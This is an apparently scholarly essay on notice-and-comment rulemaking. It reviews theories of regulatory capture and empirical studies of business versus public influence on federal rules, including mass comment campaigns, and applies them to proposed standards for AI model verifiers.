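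This arithmetic is incomplete, because people do write to agencies, sometimes in great numbers. Some write from conviction, and some give money to groups that write for them. The political scientist James Q. Wilson predicted that firms facing concentrated costs would tend to capture the agency unless an energetic advocate took up the public's cause. Wilson was optimistic that environmental groups would do this, according to Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). But such groups depend on donors, who rarely hear about technical rules. Wagner cites a search of major newspapers that found references to only about 15% of ninety federal standards for toxic air pollution.

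Firms with a strong incentive to lobby do not always succeed. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters 2019) tested this idea on petitions asking three federal agencies to make or change rules, and found that business requests had little influence on the agencies. Walters also distinguishes "corrosive" capture, in which firms weaken a rule, from "anti-competitive" capture, in which they seek rules that burden their rivals. In the example, a firm that could easily afford the $20 million might support the standard if it expected the cost to put a smaller competitor out of business.

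### Information capture

Olson was concerned with the difficulty of organising people. Wagner, a law professor, adds the difficulty of understanding the material once they have organised. She uses "information capture" to mean gaining control of a rule through excessive information, which other participants and the agency must then spend resources processing. She blames "filter failure", the failure of administrative law to make participants condense what they submit. Appeal courts limit the length of lawyers' briefs, but a commenter can send an agency thousands of pages, and the agency has to consider them.

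Wagner argues that the courts have made this worse. A party that wants to sue over a rule must generally have raised its objection during the comment period, in specific and well-documented terms. A firm that might sue therefore has good reason to raise every objection it can. The agency, fearing a lawsuit, answers at length. Even for minor rules, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically writes more than a hundred pages of responses. Courts have sent rules back because the agency explained too little, but Wagner found no case where a court rejected a rule because the explanation was too long or too hard to follow.

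Suppose a consumer group raises $100,000, enough for one good comment. A firm then files 3,000 pages of test results that it already had, and checking them would take another $150,000 of experts' time. The group drops out, or sends a short letter that ignores the results. The agency is left with one account of the data, from a party that can also sue the agency. Older theories of capture relied on campaign contributions or the promise of a job in the industry. Wagner's theory explains how capture can happen without a corrupt official or any intent by the firm to overwhelm anyone.

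The legal scholar Steven Croley is more optimistic. He argues that if one group gives an agency incomplete or biased information, its opponents can challenge that information. Wagner replies that they can do so only if they can afford to keep taking part. Who is right may therefore differ from one rule to the next, depending partly on the opponents' funding. Wagner accepts that a poorly funded group can use the same tactics when an issue is prominent enough.

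Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI dockets. In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer than half as many sources as universities or civil society groups did, though they should have cited many if they were flooding officials with research. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

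This is good evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which firms outdo everyone else in citing research. It is weaker evidence against Wagner's version, which is about bulk. Comparing comments of equal length removes differences in bulk, and the researchers left out attached reports. They also chose dockets that led to a government response such as guidance or a report, and a firm has little reason to build a record for challenging a report in court. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses, so firms may be leaving the legal groundwork to their associations.

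### When the drafter anticipates objections

An agency that expects a fight with an industry may soften its draft rule before publishing it. Bell's *Bending the Rules* says scholars have long thought that agencies do this to avoid political and legal trouble. The political scientist Brian Libgober modeled this idea formally in *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020).

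Judge-Lord describes a 2018 version of the model in *Formalizing the Theory*. The possible policies lie along a scale. The drafter has a preferred point on it but also gives some weight to what each outside group wants, and has to guess the wishes of any group that stays silent. A group's loss grows with the square of the distance between the final policy and its own preferred point. Group *i* comments if

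E[*u* | *p*] > E[*u* | *z*] + *c*

where *u* is the group's satisfaction with the outcome, *p* is what it really wants, *z* is the drafter's guess and *c* is the cost of commenting. In words, it comments if correcting the guess is worth more than the comment costs. A group that cannot afford to comment is stuck with the drafter's guess.

Suppose a rule sets how many hours a verifier must test a model. The drafter would choose 100 hours on its own, and the firms want 20. If the drafter gives three-quarters of the weight to its own view and a quarter to the firms', its best choice is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20, or 80 hours. If it already knows what the firms want, it will publish a draft that requires 80 hours. The firms then have nothing to correct, so they send no comments, and the final rule also requires 80 hours. Their influence has cut the test by 20 hours, but the docket contains no record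 of it.

If the drafter wrongly believes that the firms want 60 hours, the draft will be 90 hours. The firms then have a reason to comment, and the final figure falls to 80.

A drafter can also propose a stricter rule than it wants so that it can appear to make concessions. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* credits a 2007 paper by Shapiro with the suggestion that agencies may "over-propose" in this way. The table compares the three situations. The firms' real influence is the difference between the final rule and the 100 hours the drafter would have chosen alone.

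| Situation | Draft (hours) | Final rule (hours) | Visible change | Firms' real influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter knows what the firms want | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Drafter guesses wrongly | 90 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Drafter ignores the firms but pads the draft | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Many studies of public comment measure only the visible change between the draft and the final rule, but here that change is largest when there is no influence.

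The resulting error probably affects some groups more than others. Officials who deal with an industry every week know what it wants, and their drafts may already allow for it. A tenants' association or a patients' group is more likely to tell them something unexpected. A comparison of drafts and final rules would then understate firms' influence relative to the public's. *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure* (2016) describes contacts before the draft as often informal and rarely public. Yet according to Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski's *Democratizing Rule Development*, agencies are generally most open to alternatives at this stage.

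Early drafts and meeting records would help researchers see what happened before publication. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, instead measured how firms' stock prices moved in the hours after agencies announced rules. Prices can reveal a gain that comparing texts would miss, provided investors had not already expected it.

Although theory predicts that regulated firms will dominate comment, an unchanged draft is not evidence that they got their way. The drafter may have ignored everybody, or the firms may have been content with the draft from the start. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule may match one group's wishes without that group having captured the agency.

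The model also implies that if groups know how much weight the drafter gives them and comment only to change the policy, every rule that attracts comments will change, but many do not. Judge-Lord solves this by letting comments alter the weights, for example by drawing in members of Congress, so that groups can misjudge their chances. A group may also comment to please its members or to preserve its right to sue. A large number of industry comments may therefore mean that the firms expected to lose.

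### Comment as an alarm for legislators

Comment may also matter because it can alert legislators when an agency strays from the law. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) argues that legislators cannot watch every agency, and that it takes less effort to let the people a law was meant to help raise a "fire alarm".

Congress needs warning before a rule is final, because it may be unable to undo the rule afterward. Suppose the House wants 100 hours of testing, the Senate wants 40, and they compromise on a law intended to produce 70. If the agency adopts 50, the Senate will prefer that to the compromise and refuse to reverse it. Before the rule takes effect, however, legislators can act together to protect their bargains. They might, for example, add a clause to a large spending bill that bars several agencies from spending money to depart from what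 Congress agreed. The Senate might accept losing the 50-hour rule because the same bill protected bargains it cared about more. Procedures that force an agency to announce its plans and move slowly give legislators time to do this.

On this theory, comment can work even if the agency ignores it. It also requires less from the public than Wagner's account suggests, since a short letter pointing out that a test lasts only an hour may be enough to alert a congressional office. But somebody still has to read the draft and see the problem, so Olson's difficulty remains. The theory also holds that procedure can slow an agency down, but its example is formal rulemaking, a more demanding process that lets interested people cross-examine witnesses at a hearing. Ordinary notice-and-comment gives them no such right.

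McCubbins and colleagues also argue that legislators "stack the deck" by choosing procedures that favour the groups they meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested this on a reform of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the new payment system's intended beneficiaries. This is only one reform, but it suggests that an open comment period may favour those who stand to lose from a law over those it was meant to help.

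In a model by Potter (2013), in *Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy?*, agencies use interest groups' feedback to win concessions from the politicians who oversee them. Agencies may also avoid notice-and-comment altogether. Carroll and Rothenberg (2020), in *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures*, note that agencies frequently claim to be exempt and that courts typically agree.

### Industry comments as needed information

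In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) ask why comments would influence regulators, who do not stand for election. One answer is that firms have information regulators need. In the smoked-fish case, the processors understood better than the Food and Drug Administration how the required heat would affect whitefish. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. If most such comments come from industry, the imbalance may partly reflect firms' greater technical knowledge.

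This is a reasonable defence of industry comments, but it does not show that the information in them is complete. A firm facing a $20 million cost will readily explain why a test is impractical, but may not mention that its engineers have found a cheaper way to run it. A regulator can allow for this bias if it has its own experts or if a rival firm has reason to disclose the cheaper method. McCubbins and colleagues similarly argue that an agency depends less on well-organised interests when it can produce its own information and pay for poorly organised groups to take part.

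### Which premises fit AI verifiers

AI verification fits Olson's conditions well. The FRONTIER Act would require only the very largest developers to hire a verifier, while the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would be spread across the population. Each person might have much more than $1 at stake, possibly their life, but one letter would be very unlikely to change the standard. However, nonprofits such as the Institute for Law & AI already study the verifier model closely and could act as the advocates Wilson had in mind.

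Developers also hold much of the technical knowledge. Critics of the industry cited by Tran and colleagues point out that developers control computing power and data that outside researchers need. An outside engineer who can see that 20 questions are too few may still be unable to check a developer's claim that a 500-turn test would delay a product by a month.

Wagner's theory applies better to the government's licensing rules than to the verifiers' own tests. Courts could review the licensing rules, so developers would have reason to build a long record. A verifier that invited comments voluntarily could limit each comment to ten pages, so developers would gain little by trying to overwhelm it with material.

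A developer that pays the verifier has a simpler way to influence it than commenting. Suppose a verifier has five clients that pay equal fees, and one of them mentions during contract talks that 100 hours of testing is too long. The verifier would lose a fifth of its income if that client left. It might publish a draft standard that requires 60 hours, receive no complaints from developers and adopt the draft unchanged. In the terms of Libgober's model, the verifier gives this client's wishes great weight and knows exactly what they are, so the client has no need to comment. An outsider would have to see the contracts and correspondence to detect the influence. The risk of losing its licence or reputation would give the verifier a reason to resist the client.

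The alarm theory may be the most useful one for verifiers, because it does not depend on whether they are willing to listen. A comment could alert the official who grants licences, who could then demand a longer test. But this would work only if verifiers had to publish their methods before using them, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor SB 813 requires that.

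## Studies of who comments and whose comments change rules

Businesses comment on most federal rules more than other groups do, and several large studies have found that they also win more of the changes they ask for. Other studies have found no such advantage. The results depend partly on the agency and on how researchers measure influence.

### Who comments

Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), one of the first systematic studies, examined the comments on eleven rules at three agencies. Businesses dominated the comments at the EPA and the federal road-safety agency, but not at the Department of Housing and Urban Development.

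*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) covers almost 1,700 comments on over 30 rules, mainly on labour and transport. Businesses wrote over 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) compares these shares with those for 90 EPA standards, issued from 1994 to 2009, that limit toxic air pollution from particular industries, such as boat building. Industry sent 81% of the comments on these standards and public interest groups 4%, or 35 comments per rule against 2.4. Industry commented on every rule and public interest groups on fewer than half. State governments sometimes argued for stronger protection, though they often disagreed with one another.

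Public interest groups sent an average of nearly ten comments on rules that major newspapers covered and 1.35 on other rules. Since about 60% of the coverage appeared after the comment period had closed, the groups' involvement may have attracted the newspapers, rather than the reverse.

Wealthier organisations are also more likely to comment, even compared with others of the same kind. For *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) compiled 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation after the financial crisis, and linked 52,672 of them to organisations whose wealth they could look up. Banks and other groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to change these rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least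 one rule, against 2% of credit unions, which are non-profit. Banks that commented had over three times the average assets of banks that did not. The gap was wider among non-profits, where those that commented had average assets of about $98 million, against $9 million for those that did not.

Counting letters can understate how much companies contribute, because their letters can be much longer than individuals'. *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,621 distinct letters on 25 SEC rules about corporate governance, such as what companies must disclose and what rights shareholders have. Individuals sent 4,122 of them and listed companies only 327, but the individuals' letters averaged 368 words and the companies' 2,186. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) summarises other research that found a similar pattern, in which individuals tend to send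 mass comments with little new information, while organised interests send very long ones, apparently to build a record for later lawsuits.

### Contacts before the draft

The imbalance was far greater before the EPA published its drafts. The dockets for the air-pollution standards listed an average of 178 earlier contacts per rule. Industry averaged 84 informal contacts, such as letters, calls and meetings, and 86 written exchanges about the EPA's formal requests for information. State regulators averaged nine contacts and public interest groups 0.7. The EPA took almost four years, on average, to produce a draft, and then usually allowed 60 to 90 days for comments.

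The EPA had good reason to talk to industry. The law required it to base its limits on what the best-performing plants already achieved, and the plants held much of that information. The agency started more than a third of the informal written exchanges. Wagner and colleagues quote an official, interviewed by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who said that an agency working alone from textbooks would write "ridiculous" rules.

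A company can give an agency a draft rule as well as facts. A corporate official told Coglianese about spending about nine months on a 300-page document that contained a complete draft regulation and supporting technical data. The company gave it to the agency before the agency had really begun its own work. "It had a tremendous impact," the official said. A later commenter who wanted a different rule would have been arguing against a text that the company had helped to shape.

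Kimberly Krawiec found the same pattern in finance in *Don't 'Screw Joe the Plummer'* (2013), a study of the early stages of the Volcker Rule, a part of Dodd-Frank that restricts banks' trading for their own profit. Financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for more than 90% of the meetings agencies held on the rule before proposing it.

Small firms can be left out of these meetings too. Dodd-Frank also required the Federal Reserve to limit debit card fees, but exempted banks with under $10 billion in assets. Small banks feared that card networks would apply the lower fees to everyone, so their trade association asked the Federal Reserve to make the networks keep a separate price schedule for exempt banks. Officials met individually with several large banks but no small ones, and they did not grant the request. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that lobbying by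 the large banks is one possible explanation for the decision.

None of these counts measures influence directly. A call in which an official asks how a furnace works counts the same as one in which a company asks for an exemption. The EPA also had no duty to record contacts before the draft, so its lists are incomplete. And because companies were involved before any draft existed, researchers have no version written without them to compare with the published one. The timing of the contacts still matters, because comments lead to smaller changes than the earlier stages do, according to a 2012 study by Susan Webb Yackee cited in Dwidar and Thomas's *The Limits of the Revolving Door*.

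The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that agencies consult more when they expect helpful feedback and less when they expect damaging criticism. Potter also found that agencies write longer and less readable rules when interest groups are watching closely and a court challenge is likely. A docket with few comments may therefore mean that officials made it hard for people to object.

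### Whose comments change the text

Golden found no clear evidence of undue business influence, even though businesses participated heavily. But Golden studied only eleven rules, too few to rule out a moderate advantage. Yackee and Yackee reached a different conclusion from a larger sample. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule had moved in that direction. Final rules tended to move the way business commenters wanted, but not the way other commenters wanted. The effect was stronger when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

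For each rule in the air-pollution study, the EPA listed an average of 22 significant issues that commenters had raised, and it made changes on 13 of them. About 83% of the changes weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA turned down about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the requests were for weaker rules. Even if the EPA had treated both sides identically, most of its changes would have favoured industry. The imbalance therefore came mainly from who asked for changes and only partly from how the EPA responded.

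The EPA rarely named the commenters behind a change, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that industry had asked for every weakening and public interest groups for every strengthening. The student coders often disagreed, particularly about changes that favoured the public interest groups. The researchers also could not tell large changes from small ones, though fewer than a fifth of the changes concerned only paperwork or deadlines.

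Court decisions give some independent evidence that the rules were too weak. Six of the 90 rules were litigated to a judgment, and environmental groups won five of those cases. These six may not be typical, because groups choose which rules to challenge. The theory that comments alert Congress when an agency strays from the law seems to fit technical rules like these poorly. Members of Congress wrote to the EPA about only 16 of the 90 rules, and the researchers found no hearings on any of them.

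The EPA revised 70% of the rules after they became final, an average of four times each. Industry and public interest groups were more evenly matched at this stage, but a group that drops out can lose what it gained earlier. Coglianese describes an EPA rule on wood preserving that drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, but only three of them went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund did not join the lawsuit, and the litigation undercut positions they had won through their comments.

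#### Companies' letters to the SEC

Du and colleagues tried to trace individual changes to individual letters. With GPT-4's help, they identified 49 material changes between the SEC's drafts and its final rules. They classed 28 as favouring managers, 13 as favouring shareholders and eight as neutral. When the SEC explains a change, it cites letters on both sides. A letter that favoured managers or shareholders gained a point each time the SEC cited it in discussing a change that favoured the same group, and lost a point when the change favoured the other group.

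One draft SEC rule would have made company directors and officers wait 120 days before trading shares under a new trading plan. Chevron, FedEx and others objected that this was too long, while the AFL-CIO, a union federation, supported a long wait. The SEC cut the minimum to 90 days, so the companies' letters gained a point and the AFL-CIO's lost one.

About 96% of the listed companies' letters favoured managers. The SEC cited 61% of companies' letters in its final rules, but only 7% of individuals'. Among letters on the same rule, companies' letters scored about a third of a point higher on average than academics' letters.

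This scoring method is more precise than counting comments, but it may exaggerate the companies' success. More than half of the material changes favoured managers, so any pro-manager letter that the SEC cited often would have scored well even if the SEC had made those changes for its own reasons. Du and colleagues do not claim that the letters caused the changes. They treat the letters as the visible part of a broader effort that may include private meetings.

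They also found that over the three days around the release of a final rule, shares fell by about 0.7% relative to the market in companies whose pro-manager letters the SEC had cited in making a pro-manager change. Shares in companies that had not succeeded in this way rose by about 0.7%. Investors apparently thought the successful companies' managers had gained at shareholders' expense. A company's comment may therefore reflect what suits its executives rather than what is good for the business.

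### What makes a comment succeed

Carpenter and colleagues found that comments from richer banks and listed companies shared more phrases with the text that agencies added to their final rules. The pattern was less clear for non-profits, and having a large base of volunteers did not help them. The researchers attribute much of the listed companies' advantage to expertise. Richer companies used more financial terms and legal citations, and each additional legal citation was associated with about 14 more matching words. Campaign donations and disclosed lobbying spending explained little of the advantage.

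A longer comment has room for more technical terms and more phrases that can match, so some of the apparent effect of expertise may come from length. Disclosed spending also leaves out a lot. Libgober and Carpenter (2024), in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, point out that exceptions in the disclosure law let many powerful advocates describe their work as lawyering.

Du and colleagues suggest instead that regulators may pay more attention to commenters who can afford to sue. They had GPT-4 score each letter's sophistication, including its evidence, expertise and clarity. Letters with higher scores were more successful, but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for who sent them.

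If expertise is decisive, a charity that hires a good engineer and a good lawyer could do almost as well as a large company. If regulators are mainly afraid of lawsuits, the charity would also need a concrete injury and enough money to go to court. Both explanations may be partly true, because a general score for sophistication could miss the one technical detail that changed an official's mind.

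Some outsiders have succeeded through expertise. Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group, wrote one of the five highest-scoring comments in the Dodd-Frank study. The group pointed out that a restriction on banks' investments did not cover the investments of their top employees, and the SEC extended the rule to cover them. The highest-scoring comment, which a law firm wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others, was also specific about what to change. It included a marked-up copy of the SEC's draft, and the agency adopted several of the edits.

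#### Former officials and coalitions

Hiring former government officials as lobbyists may influence rules less than critics of lobbying assume. Dwidar and Thomas followed 50 interest groups from 2000 to 2016 and collected 1,849 of their comments. The groups employed 749 lobbyists, of whom 56% had worked for the federal government. Comments from groups with a larger share of former officials among their lobbyists did not have more text in common with the final rules. The same was true of groups with a larger share of lobbyists who had worked in federal agencies.

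The researchers had expected the opposite and call the result "genuinely surprising". But it is weaker evidence about former agency staff than about former officials in general, because only 49 of the lobbyists had worked in an agency. The main statistical models also used only 610 observations. Former officials may be most valuable before a draft appears, because they know whom to call and what the agency is planning, and a study of comments would not measure that.

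*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) is more encouraging for groups with little money. Across nearly 350 rules, agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group. Business-dominated coalitions and bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage. Dwidar thinks that diverse coalitions supply better information, and that agreement between unlike groups makes a request more credible. Another possibility is that such groups can agree only on modest requests, which are easier to grant. The study compared coalitions with one another, so it does not show that a diverse coalition would do better than a large company commenting alone.

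A second study by Dwidar, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, examined groups that try to represent their most disadvantaged members. Joining a coalition did not in itself make these groups more influential, though diverse membership and money both helped.

Professional help also seems to matter for the environmental justice movement, which opposes placing pollution in poor and minority communities. In the 182 rulemakings that *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* covers, local community groups and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get what they asked for. Agencies were more likely to make substantive changes when public interest law organisations raised the same concerns.

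### How researchers measure influence

Several of these studies compare the wording of comments with that of rules. Carpenter and colleagues counted the words in phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule, but not in the draft. Dwidar and Thomas used plagiarism-detection software to find matches of at least six words, and adjusted for text the comment shared with the draft.

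Suppose a comment proposes that "a verifier must test each model in conversations of at least 200 turns". A measure based on shared wording would give the comment no credit if the agency adopted the idea but wrote "testing shall include extended interactions". It would count the comment as a success if the agency repeated the whole sentence in its explanation and then rejected it. The two texts may also match because both copied a phrase from another source, such as an industry manual.

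The researchers have checked for some of these errors. Dwidar and Thomas removed the agencies' replies to comments from 58% of the final rules, and the scores hardly changed. For the coalition study, Dwidar removed quotations of the draft from one year's comments, and this also had little effect on the scores. These checks make the measure more credible, but they cannot detect ideas that officials reworded. The method also cannot score a comment that persuaded an agency to abandon a rule, though agencies withdrew fewer than 2% of the proposals in the sample.

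The table lists the main methods and how each can go wrong.

| Method | Used by | Overstates influence if | Understates influence if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comments and rules to see which way the rule moved | Yackee and Yackee | The agency was going to make the change anyway | The draft already gave the group what it wanted |
| Counting the changes that an agency attributes to comments | Wagner and colleagues | Most of the changes are trivial | A few of the changes are very large |
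| Matching phrases | Carpenter and colleagues, Dwidar and Thomas | The agency quotes a comment in order to reject it | The agency adopts the idea in its own words |
| Linking cited letters to changes | Du and colleagues | The agency cites a letter to support its own plan | The agency does not cite the letter that persuaded it |
| Watching share prices | Libgober and Carpenter (2018), in *Lobbying with Lawyers* | Other news moves the price | Investors expected the change, or only managers gain |

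None of these methods can reliably detect a draft that already reflects firms' wishes, or one that an agency has padded so that it can make concessions later. Wagner and colleagues doubt that the EPA padded its drafts. Courts consider each objection separately, so the agency could not defend a rule by arguing that it had compromised with industry overall, and it could not predict how many objections would arrive. This is a good argument against padding a whole rule, but an official could still pad a single number. *Policy Influence* also suggests that groups may decide whether to campaign partly based on their chances of success, which makes it harder to tell what their efforts achieved.

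The EPA's records of early contacts support the suspicion that comparing drafts with final rules understates firms' influence more than it understates outsiders' influence. Each group's share of comments is easier to measure, and those figures are more reliable than any estimate of influence.

### Differences between agencies

Industry's 81% share of comments on toxic air pollution is much higher than the 57% business share that Yackee and Yackee found for labour and transport. A rule about emissions from one type of factory affects a well-organised industry, and in most places no one else it affects is likely to read it. Tenants and workers affected by rules on housing or working conditions often have an organisation to speak for them.

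Steven Rashin studied thousands of comments to the SEC and found that a commenter's resources did not predict success, but Pamela Ban and Hye Young You found that the SEC was more likely to name organisations that spent more on lobbying. Both findings could be correct, because the SEC can name an organisation without making the changes it asked for. Rashin's result is also compatible with that of Du and colleagues, since companies could do better than academics without the richest companies doing best.

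The Dodd-Frank comments went to seven agencies, but most went to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Patterns in the whole set may therefore be weak evidence about the smaller agencies.

An agency's habits can also broaden participation. Wendy Wagner and three co-authors studied three agency programmes for *Deliberative Rulemaking* (2021) and found broader deliberation than in the air-pollution rules, so industry does not dominate every technical programme to the same extent.

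### How far the results apply to AI tests

The finding on early contacts is the most likely to apply to AI standards. The EPA needed to know how factories worked, and a verifier needs access to a developer's model and often to its engineers. The verifier and developer would have to talk regularly to carry out an assessment, while a public interest group would have no similar reason to take part. The EPA also kept a partial record of its contacts, whereas a verifier might regard its own as confidential business information.

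The government's licensing rules could have the same problem. Wagner and colleagues argue that tight deadlines can make an agency depend more on the companies it regulates, because it has no time to gather information elsewhere. The EPA took almost four years to draft a typical air-pollution standard, while the FRONTIER Act would allow 180 days for the whole licensing rule.

The EPA's exact percentages would probably not hold for AI standards. AI attracts far more press attention than emissions from boat building, and several nonprofits already specialise in it, so a rule on licensing AI verifiers would probably draw a more balanced set of comments than the EPA received. But attention may fade by the fourth time a verifier revises a benchmark, and a small nonprofit could not comment on every revision by every verifier.

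The results on wealth need more adjustment. The Dodd-Frank study compared thousands of organisations, from small credit unions to the largest banks. The FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a verifier would apply only to a few very rich developers, so differences in wealth among them would matter little. The comparison between large and small banks in the dispute over debit card fees is more relevant. A small AI company might be exempt from verification, but its customers might still expect it to pass the same tests. It would then have an interest in the standard but might have no contact with the people writing it.

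Expertise may be more evenly spread in AI than in banking or pollution control. An independent researcher without access to a developer's private data could still spot a weak test by reading the draft, much as Occupy the SEC spotted a loophole. But expertise may not be enough to change a rule. Academics' letters to the SEC averaged about 5,100 words, the longest of any group's, but did worse than companies' letters.

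The EPA made changes on more than half of the significant issues that commenters raised, but it knew a court could review its answers. The largest difference for a private verifier is that it would not face this legal pressure, so its response rate could be much lower.

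## Mass comment campaigns and machine-written comments

Groups that lack a company's legal and engineering staff can sometimes submit more comments than it does. Advocacy groups have sent American agencies tens of millions of form letters since 2005, but researchers have found little evidence that larger campaigns win more changes to proposed rules. Language models have since made letters cheaper to produce and harder to trace to a real person.

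### Who organises mass campaigns

In a mass comment campaign, an organisation typically writes a short letter and asks its supporters to send it to the agency under their own names. When the EPA proposed a rule in 2014 on which waters federal pollution law protects, it received over a million comments, about 90% of them campaign letters, according to Brookings' *More than spam?*.

*Public Pressure*, by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, identifies the organisations behind more than 40 million comments on federal rules from 2005 to 2020. Judge-Lord searched for comments that shared ten-word phrases and then, with assistants, worked out which coalition had supplied the wording. Public interest coalitions ran 183 of the 244 campaigns in a hand-coded sample. Their campaigns drew about 205,000 comments on average, against 50,000 for campaigns by private interests, so comment counts tend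 to favour the side with less money.

Only a few organisations can run campaigns on this scale, however. Ten organisations, nine of them environmental groups, generated 44% of all comments on the federal website Regulations.gov. Ten dockets attracted 34% of the comments. Only one of the hundred most prolific organisers was a public interest group on the political right. A large number of comments may show little more than that a rule interests a group with a long mailing list. An obscure testing standard could matter as much to the public and attract no campaign.

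Companies with many customers can also generate large numbers of comments. Axcess Financial, a payday lender, generated almost 700,000 in a single campaign against a federal rule on payday loans, three times as many as Greenpeace generated in 15 campaigns.

### Whether numbers change rules

In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues compared 1,049 comment campaigns on 22 Obama-era EPA rules with a sample of 417 comments that companies and other organisations had written themselves. To measure success, they recorded whether each rule had become stricter or more lenient in up to five respects, such as its deadlines or the number of facilities it covered. They checked these changes against what each comment had requested.

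| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA mentioned in its responses | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average share of requests that matched the final rule | 26% | 42% |

The EPA acknowledged campaigns as often as other comments, but discussed them much less. Large campaigns did no better than small ones on either mentions or matches. Half the campaigns had 285 letters or fewer, while the average was 8,083, so there was plenty of variation to test for an effect of size.

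The difference in matches is harder to interpret. Environmental groups and their allies ran most of the campaigns, while regulated companies wrote most of the other comments. Once the researchers allowed for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Campaigns by regulated companies matched the final rule on 39% of points, compared with 16% for campaigns by groups that wanted stricter rules. The EPA may therefore have been turning down requests for stricter rules whether or not they came from a campaign. The researchers would also have counted a campaign as a failure if it asked for a stricter rule and succeeded only in stopping the EPA from weakening its draft.

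Judge-Lord argues in *Policy Influence* that comparing form letters with technical comments is a mistake, because the same organisation often sends both. At the Sierra Club, for example, lawyers write the technical comment, and members send letters meant to give it political weight. On this view, researchers should ask whether a coalition does better when it adds a letter campaign to its technical comment.

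Two EPA rules show why mass comment campaigns may not help groups win changes. On the waters rule, 15 environmental organisations backed a 69-page technical comment with about 944,000 letters and won some of the changes they wanted. On a rule about fine-particle pollution, a coalition of three organisations ran no campaign and received the same success score. Across 228 coalitions, Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns helped. Public interest campaigns were much less successful than private ones. Groups may save their campaigns for fights they expect to lose, so these results do not mean that letters backfire.

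Campaigns might still work through Congress. Members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rulemaking when a group had mobilised the public, and coalitions did better when more legislators supported them. But legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. Even if mass comments alert legislators to a problem, those who respond may not help the people who commented.

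The number of organisations in a coalition may matter more than the number of letters. Judge-Lord found that agencies were more likely to change a rule's text when larger coalitions raised environmental justice concerns. Dwidar also found that larger coalitions had more influence, especially on issues that attracted little attention. A mass campaign draws attention to an issue, so it may make a large coalition less influential.

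The most famous campaigns had different outcomes. *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (Mendelson, 2011) reports that in 2003 the FCC received over a million comments on a plan to let media companies own more outlets, and that 99.9% of them opposed it. The FCC went ahead anyway. In 2014 it proposed letting internet providers sell faster access to customers who paid more, then reversed its position after nearly four million people had commented. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the final rule acknowledged their views without answering specific comments. Some scholars credit the campaign, but President Obama had also publicly called for strong rules before the FCC decided, so the comments may not have been decisive.

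#### Requests for clarification

Whether an agency agrees with a comment seems to depend more on how much the comment asks for than on how many commenters raise the issue. In a study for the Mercatus Center, Stuart Shapiro examined 708 issues that commenters had raised on 12 federal rules, each with an economic impact of at least $100 million. Agencies agreed with 54% of requests to clarify a rule's wording, 38% of requests to change its substance, and 14% of objections to its legal basis. When several commenters raised an issue, the agency wrote a longer reply but was no more likely to agree. Shapiro left out rules with more than 2,500 comments because they would have taken too long to code, so this result may not hold for the largest campaigns.

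A request for clarification can change the substance of a standard. If a draft requires "extended" conversations with an AI model, a commenter who asks how many turns count as extended may get the drafter to commit to a number. The drafter can grant the request without admitting a mistake, which may be why such requests succeed.

### Why agencies do not count votes

Courts ask whether an agency has answered the significant points in the comments it receives, and 50,000 copies of a letter contain the same points as one copy. In *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), the law professor Michael Herz concludes that the extra copies add nothing in most cases. *Policy Influence* describes how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau responded to several campaigns. The bureau wrote that a rough count might indicate public interest in a topic, but that it had to decide on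 "the facts and the law".

Sometimes a statute makes public preferences irrelevant. The Fish and Wildlife Service received about 670,000 comments on whether to list the polar bear as a threatened species. The Endangered Species Act requires the government to make that decision solely on the best scientific and commercial data available, and more letters expressing affection for polar bears would not have provided evidence about sea ice.

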